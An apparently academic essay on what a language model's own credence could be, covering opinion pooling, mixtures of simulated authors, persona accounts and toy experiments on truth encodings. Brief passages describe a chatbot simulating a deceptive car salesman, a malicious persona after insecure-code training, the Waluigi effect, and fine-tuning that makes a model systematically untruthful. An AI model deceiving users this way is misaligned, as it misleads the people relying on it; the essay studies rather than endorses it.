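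A better candidate is an ideal observer of text, someone who knows how often each author writes any given thing and sees only the page. Pennock and Wellman describe a similar figure, the "supra Bayesian", a real or imaginary person who treats everyone else's opinions as evidence and updates by Bayes' rule. This avoids the puzzle of group belief, since the credence belongs to one individual. But the observer also needs to know how likely each combination of opinions is in each state of the world. The mixture formula gives only the probability that an author writes "B", not the probability that the author writes it when B is true.

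The gap matters because the weights in the example have two meanings. In Raiffa's theorem, A is a fact that everyone has learned, and author 1 gains weight for having predicted it. In a document, somebody has merely written "A". Suppose A is false and two readers know it. The first wants to predict the next sentence, and should still put a weight of 0.9 on author 1 as the writer and expect "B" to follow with a probability of 0.82. The second wants to know whether B is true and weights the authors by how well they predicted the facts. This reader should put a weight of only 0.1 on author 1, and so have a credence of 0.18 in B. The readers use the same authors and the same rule, and both are correct, because the first credence is about what the document will say next and the second is about the world.

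The distinction also helps with an objection by Julia Staffel. Two pollsters, Ann and Nate, have equally good records and so equal weights. Ann then gives a true proposition 0.8 and Nate gives it 0.2. Once its truth is known, Raiffa's rule moves their weights to 0.8 and 0.2, so if Ann next gives something 0.9 and Nate gives it 0.1, the pooled figure is 0.74. Staffel thinks that one miss should not reduce Nate's weight so much after a long career. Pettigrew answers that a later success can restore it just as quickly, and that an observer of the coin with an unknown bias shifts just as sharply. The coin has one true bias, and a short passage usually has one author, so sharp shifts are appropriate in both cases. But nothing guarantees that exactly one of two pollsters has the right probabilities, so Staffel's objection still has force for them.

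The remaining candidate is whoever decides to rely on the pool. Romeijn (2020), in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, studies a person who hears a peer's credence q and moves part of the way towards it from her own credence r:

$$r^* = wq + (1 - w)r$$

Someone who starts at 0.4, sees a model give "yes" a probability of 0.62 and gives the model a weight of 0.5 ends up at 0.51. This is clearly that person's credence, and the model's figure is only one input to it. Romeijn shows that the shift can be an ordinary Bayesian update, provided that the person expected the adviser's answer to average 0.4, their own credence, before asking. On some further assumptions, the weight also equals the adviser's "truth-conduciveness", which is the probability that the adviser says yes to a true claim minus the probability that they say yes to a false one. An adviser who says yes to 70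 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones would get a weight of 0.4, and one whose answers were unrelated to the truth would get a weight of zero.

Linear pooling is a poor model of how to learn from experts, though. Suppose a doctor is 97 per cent confident in a dose and an equally qualified colleague, working separately, is 96 per cent confident in the same dose. Their agreement should make both more confident, as David Christensen argued, but a linear pool of their credences can never exceed 97 per cent. Romeijn reviews more formal results of this kind. If the experts and the person consulting them began with the same credences, and she defers to whatever the experts conclude from their evidence, linear pooling is consistent only in very restricted cases. Baccelli and Stewart argue that, under certain further assumptions, the logarithmic pool is the only coherent option. Romeijn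 replies that peers needn't defer to one another or start from the same credences. The user of a language model doesn't meet those conditions either, but she still has to decide how much to trust the model, and the mixture weights don't determine how much she should.

### Averaging credences loses the evidence

All these pools combine credences and ignore the evidence behind them. Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025), in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, argue that this is a mistake. In their example, Ahmed has watched 100 tosses of a coin, 30 of which were heads, and Beatrice has watched 10, with 3 heads. Both put the probability of heads on the next toss at 0.3, so their average is 0.3. But that average could represent 3 heads in 10 tosses, 30 in 100 or, if they saw no tosses in common, 33 in 110.

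The difference shows when new evidence arrives. Suppose the next ten tosses all come up heads and each person's estimate is the proportion of heads they have seen. Ahmed's estimate becomes 40/110, or 0.36, and Beatrice's becomes 13/20, or 0.65. The average of their new estimates is 0.51, while their combined evidence gives 43/120, or 0.36. If Beatrice's ten original tosses were among Ahmed's hundred, her evidence would add nothing to his. Babic and colleagues therefore recommend pooling the evidence first, without counting any of it twice, and deriving the group's credence from the total.

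A mixture over authors can carry a little more information than a bare average. If the prompt reports ten more heads, the model can predict a small change from authors like Ahmed and a large one from authors like Beatrice, so its answers to a series of prompts can reveal differences that a single probability hides. But this depends on what the authors wrote down, and twenty articles that repeat one press release count as twenty documents. Babic and colleagues require people to share their evidence and identify the overlaps. Where that is impossible, they offer their method only as a standard for judging which combinations are reasonable.

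Linear pooling sometimes loses evidence that would settle the question. Pettigrew imagines two historians, Jonathan and Josie, working in separate archives. A controversial theory is true if each archive contains a certain document. Each historian has found one of the documents but thinks it unlikely that the other has found the second, so both give the theory a low credence. Any linear pool of their credences is also low. This correctly summarizes their opinions, but their combined knowledge proves the theory. If both historians published their finds, a model could in principle combine the two reports, but a perfect predictor of either historian's next sentence would still predict doubt.

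### Sub-agents inside the network

The disagreements discussed so far have been between people outside the model. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026, first published in 2025) consider disagreement inside it in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They treat a neural network as a combination of sub-agents, each represented by its own probability distribution over outcomes such as the next token, and combine these distributions with a logarithmic pool.

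Lee and colleagues choose logarithmic pooling partly because of how networks work. The last step of a language model exponentiates a score for each token and rescales the results into probabilities. Adding scores therefore amounts to multiplying probabilities, so when the scores are a sum of contributions from different parts of the network, the output is a logarithmic pool of those parts. Training also rewards the model for giving the actual next token a high log probability, so Lee and colleagues use the log probability a sub-agent gives an outcome to measure how much it favors that outcome.

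By this measure, a sub-agent benefits from joining a group if, on average, it rates the group's outputs higher than its own. Lee and colleagues prove that a linear pool can never benefit one member without harming another. A logarithmic pool can benefit every member, but only if there are at least three possible outcomes. They compare the linear pool to a random dictatorship, in which the group picks one member by lottery and lets that member decide. Such a lottery is a drawback for a committee, but it describes a collection of documents fairly well, since one author usually decides what a passage contains.

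Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", the observation that training a model to have a desirable trait can make the opposite trait easier to elicit. Under their assumptions, they prove that if the weight on a friendly component rises while the output stays close to what it was, the weight on some opposing component must rise too. This result applies only if the network has such components. They say that their sub-agents need not be interpretable or correspond to any particular circuit or persona in a trained model.

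Another of their theorems makes it hard to use the proposal to find out who holds a credence. Any distribution that gives every outcome some probability is a logarithmic pool of as many different sub-agents as one likes. A network that gives "B" a probability of 0.82 after "A" may be perfectly predicting a linear mixture of two authors, but its output is also a logarithmic pool of three sub-agents, or three hundred, none of which has to resemble either author.

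## Candidate definitions of a model's own credence

Many different sets of authors or sub-agents can produce the same next-token distribution, so anyone who refers to a model's own credence has to choose which quantity they mean and defend the choice. There are at least five candidates, and a sixth position is that no such credence exists. They differ most clearly on how the credence should respond when a prompt changes only the apparent author.

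### What researchers mean by a model's confidence

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, defend three claims about statements such as "the model is 75 per cent confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*". Their semantic claim is that researchers generally mean such statements literally. The example can't be shorthand for a token probability, because it is about a film, not about which word comes next. Researchers also want more than a useful, well-calibrated number. Stephanie Lin and colleagues, for example, pointed out that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person, which would be an odd thing to worry about unless they thought the model might have confidence of its own.

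Keeling and Street make the metaphysical claim that language models may have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. They mean mental states like people's, which help to cause behaviour, rather than figures that an economist might calculate from someone's choices. A classifier trained on a model's internal activations can tell true statements from false ones better than chance, so the activations carry information about truth. But they note that the classifier would also work if the network had desires that happened to be stronger for true propositions. Even if the classifier does detect a belief-like state, that state need not come in degrees, as credences do.

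Keeling and Street's epistemic claim is that the usual measurements may not track credences even if models have them. Researchers ask the model for a percentage, repeat a question many times and count the answers, or read off the probability of "yes" or "true". A percentage from one reply depends partly on chance because the program samples it. Counting many replies helps, but the counts depend on the user-set temperature and any user-set rule that discards unlikely tokens. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training and discarding nothing, which leaves the trained probabilities unchanged. They still find no established mechanism that would make the counts reveal a credence. The mixture account adds a reason for doubt, since at those settings the counts reproduce the next-token distribution, including whatever part of it comes from disagreement among authors.

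### One claim and two kinds of author

The mixture formula averages over authors only. Separating what authors write from how things are takes a second sum, over world states:

$$p(w \mid x) = \sum_a \sum_s p(a \mid x)\, p(s \mid x)\, p(w \mid x, a, s)$$

Here s is a state of the world, as opposed to what anyone says or believes about it. The formula assumes that, given the text so far, knowing who is writing would give no further information about s.

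Suppose that a claim has a probability of 0.9. Half the likely authors are informed and report the truth 95 per cent of the time. The other half write "yes" 10 per cent of the time, whatever is true. The informed authors write "yes" with a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, so the probability of "yes" overall is

$$0.5 \times 0.86 + 0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.48$$

Someone who took 0.48 as the model's credence would think the claim slightly more likely to be false than true. If a new prompt raises the weight on the informed authors to 0.9, the output rises to 0.78. If the weight falls to 0.1, the output falls to 0.18, although the probability of the claim is 0.9 in every case.

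### The share of "yes" among yes and no answers

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, define a model's credence directly from its next-token probabilities. They call their proposal the Minimal Assent Connection. It starts from the probability of "yes" after the question "Is it the case that p?" That figure alone is too low, because the model may also agree with "yeah", "indeed" or "I couldn't agree more". Hofweber and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, as(p), and all the ways of dissenting, ds(p). Some probability also goes to replies that do neither, such as a statement that an AI can't discuss the subject, and they remove it by taking a ratio:

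$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

If a model gives assent a probability of 0.4, dissent 0.1 and evasive replies 0.5, its credence is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. Researchers can approximate this by counting only "yes" and "no".

The definition covers every proposition and needs only the model's own probabilities. It also allows irrational credences, because it doesn't require the credences in a claim and its negation to add up to 1. For example, a model might lean towards "yes" both when asked whether a bridge is open and when asked whether it is closed. Hofweber and colleagues would see this as a failure of the model's rationality rather than a problem with their definition, since they would treat coherence as a standard that credences should meet, not as part of what makes something a credence.

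Keeling and Street consider the same ratio and reject it. They point out that "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure" express an attitude to the claim without being plain assent or dissent. The ratio discards these replies along with the evasions, so a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.03, "no" 0.01 and "unlikely" 0.96 would have a credence of 0.75. Including the hedged replies is also difficult, because there is no obvious way to combine a 70 per cent probability of "yes" with a 12 per cent probability of "probably". The output can also change when the question is reworded from "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" to "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?"

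Hofweber and colleagues leave out hedged replies because they want to test whether a model's hedges match its credence, and the test would be circular if the hedges had helped to determine that credence. This reason is sensible, but in the case above they would be comparing the hedges with a figure that hardly any of the model's replies support.

The ratio also gives a different credence for each apparent author. In the example, it is 0.48, 0.78 or 0.18, depending on the weights. Hofweber and colleagues say that they are defining "revealed belief" and that the method fails for a model that can lie, because a lie contradicts a belief that the text doesn't show. The same problem arises without lying when a model continues a conspiracist's blog post. A sentence that only reveals the writer to be a conspiracist changes the ratio without giving any evidence about the claim, so the change can't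 be justified in the way that a person's change of credence in response to evidence can.

### The answer of a truthful, well-informed author

One candidate defines a model's credence in a claim as the probability it gives to "yes" when a truthful, well-informed writer is answering whether the claim is true. Changing the persona can't affect this probability, because the definition specifies the persona. People use a rough version of this definition when they begin a prompt by telling a chatbot that it is an expert.

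The idea works perfectly for an author who always knows the answer and always gives it, because the model's uncertainty about what that author will write equals its uncertainty about the claim. With such authors, the output in the example would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The informed authors in the example make a few mistakes, which lowers the output to 0.86.

Unsure experts are a bigger problem for this definition. If they all think "yes" is the likelier answer and write it, the output probability of "yes" is 1 however unsure they are. The definition therefore needs an author who knows the answer, and no such author exists for an open scientific question. A model might infer how that author would write by extrapolating from settled questions, but no training text shows whether the inference is correct.

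A prompt also can't make an author truthful, because it only supplies words, and anybody can write "I am an expert and I always tell the truth". If the uninformed authors in the example write that sentence twice as often as the informed ones, adding it to the prompt lowers the weight on the informed authors from a half to a third, and the output falls from 0.48 to 0.35.

Lin and colleagues' point about imitation applies here too. Even if the output probabilities were well calibrated, they could be the credences of the person the model imitates. A defender of the definition can answer that a model able to predict an ideal informant on every subject must contain the relevant information somewhere, no matter whose credence we call it. But then it would be simpler to define the credence by that information.

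### The world state behind the text

On this definition, a model's credence is p(s | x), the probability the model must assign to the world state to predict what informed authors will write. In the example it is 0.9, whatever the weights on the authors. Changing the persona should not change it unless the persona is evidence about the world state. For instance, a prompt that makes the author likely to be an oncologist also makes it more likely that the patient in the text has cancer.

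The case for this definition is that informed authors agree with one another because the state of the world affects all their answers. In the example, once one informed author has written "yes", the probability that a second will also write "yes" rises from 0.86 to 0.94. Neither has seen the other's answer, so the rise comes entirely from the state of the world. A "yes" from an uninformed author does not change this probability. A network that predicts all these patterns efficiently might well keep a single estimate of the state, as it might keep a single estimate of the time of an eclipse.

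Text alone may not determine that estimate, however. Each row of the table gives the same output.

| Probability that the claim is true | First half of the authors | Second half | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Report the truth 95% of the time | Write "yes" 10% of the time | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | Report the truth 95% of the time | Write "yes" 46% of the time | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | Report the opposite of the truth 95% of the time | Write "yes" 10% of the time | 0.48 |

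A researcher who can write prompts that isolate each group can rule out the middle row, because the first half of the authors would then write "yes" with a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.86. No such test can rule out the last row, because it swaps truth and falsehood throughout, so that reliable reporters become reliable liars, and predicts exactly the same text however many reports there are. The assumption that informed people mostly tell the truth is reasonable and is enough to choose the first row, but it doesn't come from word frequencies.

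Authors are unlikely to all be lying, but they often share errors. A variable that represents textbook claims would predict informed authors as well as one that represents the facts, and better where the textbooks are wrong. For example, a model trained only on 1870s physics would predict its training text best by representing a world in which light waves travel through an invisible aether.

Hofweber and colleagues use this possibility to argue that a pretrained model's picture of the world doesn't consist of beliefs. A false belief is defective, but nothing is wrong with imagining that one is the head chef of a French restaurant when one isn't. Pretraining only requires the internal picture to help predict text, so a false picture that predicts better isn't defective. Physicists in the 1870s also believed in the aether, and had good evidence for it, but they would have had reason to give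 it up if they had learned the truth. A model that still had to predict their papers would predict them better by keeping it. The argument is stronger against calling the estimate a belief than against using it. Someone who only wants to know how likely a claim is can rely on the 0.9, provided that it follows the facts where they differ from the textbooks.

### The credence of the Assistant

A model's credence could be defined as the degree of belief that best explains the replies of the Assistant, the character that chatbot users talk to. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an account on which post-training selects this character from the many that a pretrained model can produce, and refines its goals, beliefs and values. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, calls states attributed in this way quasi-beliefs. A system has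 a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, which leaves open whether it has a real mental state.

Hofweber and colleagues give a reason to take the Assistant's beliefs more seriously than those of other characters. Human raters can reward a model for being truthful as well as for being helpful or concise. If they do, truth becomes part of the purpose of the model's internal states, which can then qualify as beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues admit that the link to truth is indirect, because raters reward what they think is true.

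Asking the Assistant to play Darwin should make no difference to its credence that DNA exists, just as playing Hamlet doesn't change an actor's beliefs. If another character replaces the Assistant altogether, that character may have different credences. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) similarly distinguish roles from personas. A persona is a stable profile that recurs across conversations, such as the Assistant or the malicious character that can appear after researchers train a model to write insecure code. Darwin is only a role, which a model can play without changing its persona.

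Deciding what has the credence is harder. Chalmers rejects the abstract model, partly because it behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent set of beliefs fits it. He prefers a virtual entity tied to a single conversation. Jonathan Birch doubts that anything lasts through a conversation, and he calls the character an illusion. Data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas may process successive steps, and according to Birch only the transcript connects the steps.

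Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that Birch is looking in the wrong place. They argue that a character arises in the exchange between the user and one or more models, so it can survive a change of data centre. Their test for a mind is whether we can predict the conversation more efficiently by attributing mental states to a character than by using any simpler description. In their example, two friends play a queen and a bard in Dungeons & Dragons. Attributing minds to the queen and the bard helps to predict the game, but attributing minds only to the two players predicts it better, so the characters fail the test. Keeling and Street think that chatbot characters plausibly pass it. They don't argue for the theory of mind behind the test, and a reader who rejects that theory can still regard the Assistant's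 credence as a useful fiction.

Beckmann and Butlin reply to Birch that the network's internal states, and not only the transcript, carry over from one step to the next. When researchers asked Claude to write a line that rhymed with "grab it", an internal feature for "rabbit" became active before the line began and steered the words towards it. Beckmann and Butlin propose three possible bearers of mental states: the model as it runs in one conversation, the stretch of a conversation in which one persona is active, and the mechanisms behind a persona wherever they operate. The choice of bearer affects how we interpret a change in stated probability. Suppose that over a long conversation the Assistant gives way to a character that claims to be conscious, and the stated probability of some claim drops from 0.9 to 0.5. The model has changed its mind if the bearer is the model in that conversation,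 but two minds disagree if the bearer is the stretch with one persona.

Whatever the credence belongs to, developers shape how confident the Assistant sounds. Amanda Askell and colleagues warned in 2021 that an honest model must do more than imitate a humble expert. If raters prefer modest answers, the Assistant may state 70 per cent confidence in a claim even though the network assigns it 0.9 when predicting informed authors. Supporters of the persona account seem to allow for such a gap. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, quote their advice to ask what the Assistant would do "according to the beliefs of the post-trained LLM", which implies that the network has its own beliefs about the character. An interpreter can reply that the Assistant's credence has to explain all its behaviour, including how it acts when a mistake would do serious harm, and not only the percentages it states.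 That test is better but takes far more work than reading off a probability.

### Whatever stays fixed across authors

Another definition takes a model's credence to be whatever degree of belief persists when the simulated author changes, and leaves open where that credence is. A researcher asks the model about the same claim under many personas and checks whether one underlying degree of belief explains all the answers. In the example, the answers range from 0.18 to 0.78, but a single credence of 0.9, together with the habits of each group of authors, explains them all. If no single degree of belief explains the answers, the model has no credence under this definition.

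*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes roughly this kind of test, which checks whether a model's outputs are compatible with a single hidden belief state. It concludes that attributing beliefs to models can be a useful abstraction, but concedes that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that models have beliefs. Evidence from models' internal states is mixed. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found that role-play prompts hardly changed the readings of truth probes. Beckmann and Butlin, however, cite work by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues in which such readings depended on the persona.

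Things other than beliefs can also stay fixed across personas. GPT-4o mini's habit of picking the first option in a list may well do so, and so may an error that all the simulated authors share. A definition based on what persists therefore needs further conditions. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists four for a belief: the state should be accurate where we would expect the system to be right, cohere with related states, occur across different subjects, and be used by the system to produce its output. The habit of picking the first option fails at least on coherence, because reversing the list reverses the answer. A shared error may fail only on accuracy.

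The requirement of use excludes representations that a probe can read but that never affect the model's output. When a model writes as Darwin in 1882 and denies any knowledge of DNA, its activations may still represent "DNA exists" as true. If that representation has no effect on the output under any persona, it is a trace left by training rather than a belief. It could affect the output even when the model writes as Darwin, by helping to determine which modern facts he should fail to recognise.

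### No credence at all

Andreas holds that only the simulated authors have beliefs, not the model as a whole. In a footnote, he objects to work by Peter Hase and colleagues, who attribute beliefs to whole models and try to make those beliefs more consistent. On his view, two contradictory replies needn't be a fault, because they may come from different simulated authors. A change of persona changes whose belief the text expresses, and no single belief has to persist across personas. The outputs of 0.18 and 0.78 in the example are then predictions about two mixtures of people.

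Hofweber and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about pretrained models with a different argument. They distinguish carrying information from believing it. We can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the snow has no beliefs about wildlife. Similarly, we might learn that a claim has a probability of 0.9 by studying a network that doesn't believe it.

We can deny that the model has beliefs and still describe its characters as having them. Berger and Dung compare this to saying that Hamlet killed Polonius because he believed he was killing Claudius, which implies nothing about what the actor believes. They discuss an example from Shanahan and colleagues in which a chatbot is prompted to sell cars for more than they are worth, and the model's weights store the cars' true values. On this view, the belief about what a car is worth and the intention to deceive both belong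 to the salesman the model simulates.

But a model could use the same stored value to produce both an honest dealer's prices and a crooked dealer's. If so, the value persists when the persona changes, and the sceptic has to call it information rather than belief. The sceptic's disagreement with the world-state definition is then largely about what to call the value. Andreas himself allows that, in some contexts, models have beliefs in the sense that a robot's mapping system does.

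His footnote also covers only what we should expect from training on authors who disagree. People learn from sources that disagree and still form beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues would answer that people also learn from the world, which contains no contradictions, whereas a pretrained model has only the text. They add that a model could acquire a comparable connection to the world through a camera, or through training on text selected for its truth.

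For the same reason, a post-trained model's contradictions are hard to interpret. The model may have failed to form coherent beliefs, or it may have faithfully reproduced incoherent text. Hofweber and colleagues argue that researchers can tell these explanations apart only by training models on text whose consistency they control.

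## Models trained on text whose authors are known

Nobody can list everyone who wrote a commercial model's training text, so nobody can check the model's probabilities against the true mixture. Some researchers therefore write the text themselves, deciding who the authors are, how often each one writes and which statements are true. They then train a small network on this text and compare the network's behaviour with the right answer, which they can calculate.

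### An encyclopedia with contradictory authors

Andreas ran an early experiment of this kind in 2022, using an imagined encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of simple statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each type writes a third of the articles, and each article is an unsigned list of ten statements by a single author. He generated 10,000 articles and used them to train a small recurrent network, an older kind of language model than those behind today's chatbots.

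Of the articles the trained network generated, 31 per cent fitted an A-type author, 33 per cent fitted a B-type author and 36 per cent fitted only an O-type author. A perfect predictor would produce about a third of each. The small excess of O-type articles may be due to chance or to occasional errors, since a single B statement in an otherwise A-type article makes it fit only an O-type author.

A simple classifier identified the type of author with 98 per cent accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. This is probably close to the highest possible accuracy. If each token is one statement and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, an O-type author draws the first five statements from the same set one time in sixteen. At that point the article looks exactly like an A-type or B-type one, so even an ideal classifier would misidentify the author.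 O-type authors write a third of the articles, so the best possible accuracy is 1 − 1/48, or about 98 per cent.

Andreas also started the network from its average internal state for A-type articles, and it then produced A-type text 89 per cent of the time and O-type text the rest. So the network had a variable that tracked the author and affected its output.

He concludes that the network as a whole has no coherent belief about its small world, because its articles contradict one another. The design guaranteed this result, since neither set of statements is the true one and the network had no facts to estimate apart from what each author believed. The experiment supports the claim that a network infers authors from unlabelled text, but it doesn't show what happens when some authors report facts.

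### Whether the weights follow Bayes' rule

Identifying the likeliest author is easier than giving every author the right weight. Ray, Riechers and Shai, of the research organisation Simplex, tested the harder task in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* (2026). They generated sequences from two sources that use the same three symbols. Each source moves among three hidden states, which affect the next symbol, and each sequence comes from one source throughout. An ideal predictor has to work out which source is active and which state that source is in. It can combine the two in one list of six numbers:

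$$b = (w_1 b_1,\; w_2 b_2)$$

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights on the two sources, and b₁ gives the probabilities of the first source's three states, given that this source is active. If w₁ is 0.8 and b₁ is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the first half of the list is (0.40, 0.24, 0.16) and the second half sums to 0.2. Researchers call b a belief state, but the term refers to an ideal predictor's probabilities and doesn't imply that a network believes anything.

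Ray and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, to predict the next symbol. They fitted a linear map from its internal activations to b. On new sequences, the map recovered b with an R² of about 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. The same procedure on an untrained network gave about 0.45. When evidence for one source built up, the part of the activations representing the other source shrank towards zero, as the theory predicts.

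Countless mixtures can produce the same output, such as 0.62. With three possible symbols, the next-token distribution has only two free numbers, while b has five. Two sequences can therefore lead to the same next-token distribution but different mixture weights. The network's activations distinguished such sequences, even though it was trained only to predict the next symbol. In this small world, at least, a researcher can use the activations to learn about mixture weights that the output doesn't determine.

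Ray and colleagues add that a network could store the same information in other forms, and that the pattern is clearest when the network's initial values are small. Their evidence also comes from reading the activations, without an intervention like Andreas's.

In other recent experiments, models' predictions also agree closely with Bayes' rule. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), small transformers came within one bit of the exact probabilities, even on sequences much longer than those they were trained on. In *Learning Source Structure* (2026), the models had to infer both a family of sources and the particular source within it, and their predictions closely matched those of an ideal observer. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the approach to two agents who respond to each other, as people do in an interview, and reports that a transformer develops a separate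 representation for each agent.

Transformers match the mixture formula less closely when one kind of source dominates the training data. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) trains them on a mix of simple sequences, in which each symbol depends on the one before, and complex ones, in which it depends on the last three. As the share of simple sequences rises, transformers need more training to learn the complex ones and tend to predict them as if they were simple. A language model might similarly treat a rare author with complicated habits as a more common, simpler one, and its probabilities would then differ from the mixture formula's even though the formula describes the text correctly.

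### Arithmetic with reliable and unreliable agents

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, built a world in which, unlike those above, authors can be right or wrong. They wanted to explain how a network could learn to separate true statements from false ones without labels. They propose that truthful authors resemble one another. The *New York Times* and the BBC, for example, share a formal style and many beliefs, so a network that groups similar authors will form a mostly truthful group. It can then predict that a member of the group will be right about a subject, even if it has never seen that member write about it.

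In their arithmetic world, each line names an agent and gives an equation with an invented operator. Every operator has two meanings, and the researchers choose one at random to be the true one. If an operator's true meaning is addition and its false meaning is subtraction, applying it to 3 and 2 gives 5 when an agent uses the true meaning and 1 otherwise. A reliable agent uses the true meaning at least 80 per cent of the time, and an unreliable one at most 20 per cent.

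Joshi and colleagues compared two versions of this world. The table shows the pattern with four operators, but the experiment used 8 to 20.

| Agent | Operators the agent usually gets right, with a truthful cluster | Without a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 |
| C | None | 3 |
| D | None | 4 |

They trained a four-layer transformer on each version, then trained a classifier to predict, from the transformer's activations just before the answer, whether the answer would be true. They trained the classifier on half of the operators and tested it on the other half. With a cluster, what the classifier learns about the agents on operators 1 and 2 still holds on operators 3 and 4. Without one, it learns from operators 1 and 2 that C and D are never right, which is false for operators 3 and 4.

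The classifier scored higher with the cluster for every number of operators, and its scores varied much more from run to run without it. Joshi and colleagues conclude that true and false statements can be told apart only if the agents form clusters. Their results support the weaker claim that the cluster makes the signal reliable.

The researchers also tested whether the transformer could extend an agent's habits to a new case. They left the fourth operator out of the training data for four of the agents. When the training data contained a cluster, the transformer predicted true answers on that operator for the agent who had been truthful on the other three, and false answers for the one who had been untruthful. Without a cluster, it predicted mostly false answers even for the truthful agent. The agent most similar to the truthful one in the training data had been wrong about the fourth operator.

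Both tests detect a group of agents, and the group is truthful only because of how the researchers assigned the meanings. In the first test, two agents usually use one set of meanings and two usually use the other. If we swapped the labels "true" and "false" throughout, the transformer would be trained on the same kind of text and learn the same two groups. The problem of reliable liars arises here too, since the classifier can identify the truthful group only because the researchers specified which one it is.

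Joshi and colleagues also examined what the transformer computes before it answers. One classifier recovered the true answer from the transformer's activations on the hidden operator with 92 to 100 per cent accuracy, depending on the agent, and another recovered the false answer with 79 to 96 per cent accuracy. Classifiers for the answer to an unrelated operation reached at most 48 per cent. Both answers could be recovered whether the agent was truthful or untruthful. The researchers infer that the transformer works out both answers and picks one to suit the agent. If so, both answers persist when the author changes, so persistence alone doesn't show which one the transformer believes.

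### Fine-tuning a real model on true or false answers

Joshi and colleagues looked for the same effect in Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which people often hold false beliefs, such as whether blood type affects personality. Before any extra training, an automatic judge rated 39 per cent of Alpaca's answers to 164 test questions truthful. The figure was 74 per cent after the researchers fine-tuned the model (continued its training) on true answers to other questions in the set, and 10 per cent when they used false answers instead. Human judges gave lower scores in all three cases, but the pattern was the same.

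The training questions contain no facts that help with the test questions, so the model can't have improved by learning the answers. The researchers think fine-tuning moved it towards a truthful persona it already had. On the mixture account, this is a lasting increase in the weight on truthful authors, similar to the temporary increase a well-chosen prompt can produce. This explanation fits their findings that fine-tuning on a quarter as many questions worked just as well, and that fine-tuning on ordinary trivia or web-search questions didn't improve truthfulness.

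The model may also have learned simply to contradict the question. Joshi and colleagues point out that many TruthfulQA questions assume something false, so "no" is often the right answer and this habit would improve the model's score. They therefore tried a separate set of 83 common misconceptions. Fine-tuning on false answers still clearly lowered truthfulness, from 54 to 31 per cent. Fine-tuning on true answers raised it only to 59 per cent, an increase within the margin of error. The evidence that a model can learn to be generally unreliable is thus stronger than the evidence that it can learn to be generally reliable.

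### How true statements come to share a signal

Every line in the arithmetic world begins with the agent's name, which makes the author much easier to infer than in ordinary text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) removed the names and all differences in style. They assumed only that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones.

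Their training examples contain two statements, such as that the capital of France is Paris and that Churchill was British. In most examples both are correct. In the rest, the generator replaces "Paris" and "British" with attributes chosen at random. If the first statement is wrong, the second will almost certainly be wrong too, so a network that notices the first error can avoid a confident mistake on the second. With very many possible attributes, noticing lowers the average loss on the second attribute by

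$$-\rho \log \rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$$

where ρ is the share of true examples. The saving is 0.69 if half the examples are true but only about 0.06 if 99 per cent are.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on examples, 99 per cent of which were true. It memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches of training data, and then predicted the correct second attribute even after a false first statement. After about 7,500 batches, its activations began to separate true examples from false ones, and at roughly the same time its predictions after a false statement became less confident. Larger transformers trained on simple English sentences went through the same two stages.

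For this, the network needs a memory of each subject's usual attribute and a signal for whether the current text agrees with that memory. The signal works like a mixture weight on a reliable author, while the memory is closer to an estimate of the world state. However, the memory contains whatever the training text says most often. Ravfogel and colleagues accept this, and define truth in their model as the attribute that is frequent for a subject. If most authors shared a mistake, the "truth" signal would therefore mark it as true.

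One test of whether falsehoods cluster in real writing used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled the events. About 2 per cent of the labels were "certain-false", and two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak evidence that false claims cluster, because such labels usually record whether an event happened according to the article. An article that correctly reports two cancelled meetings would count as having two false events.

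Their test on Meta's openly available Llama 3 8B is more persuasive. In a factual sentence, the correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after true ones. Shifting the model's activations in the direction that separates true statements from false ones tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. This agrees with the theory, but the researchers don't claim that Llama uses the same mechanism as their small transformer.

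### Errors that agree with one another

The false statements in that experiment are random, so a network might be separating predictable text from unpredictable text rather than truth from falsehood. Krestnikov (2026) tested the two possibilities separately in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. Each of his 5,000 mathematical problems appears twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text the errors are random, and in another all wrong solutions to a given type of problem contain the same mistake.

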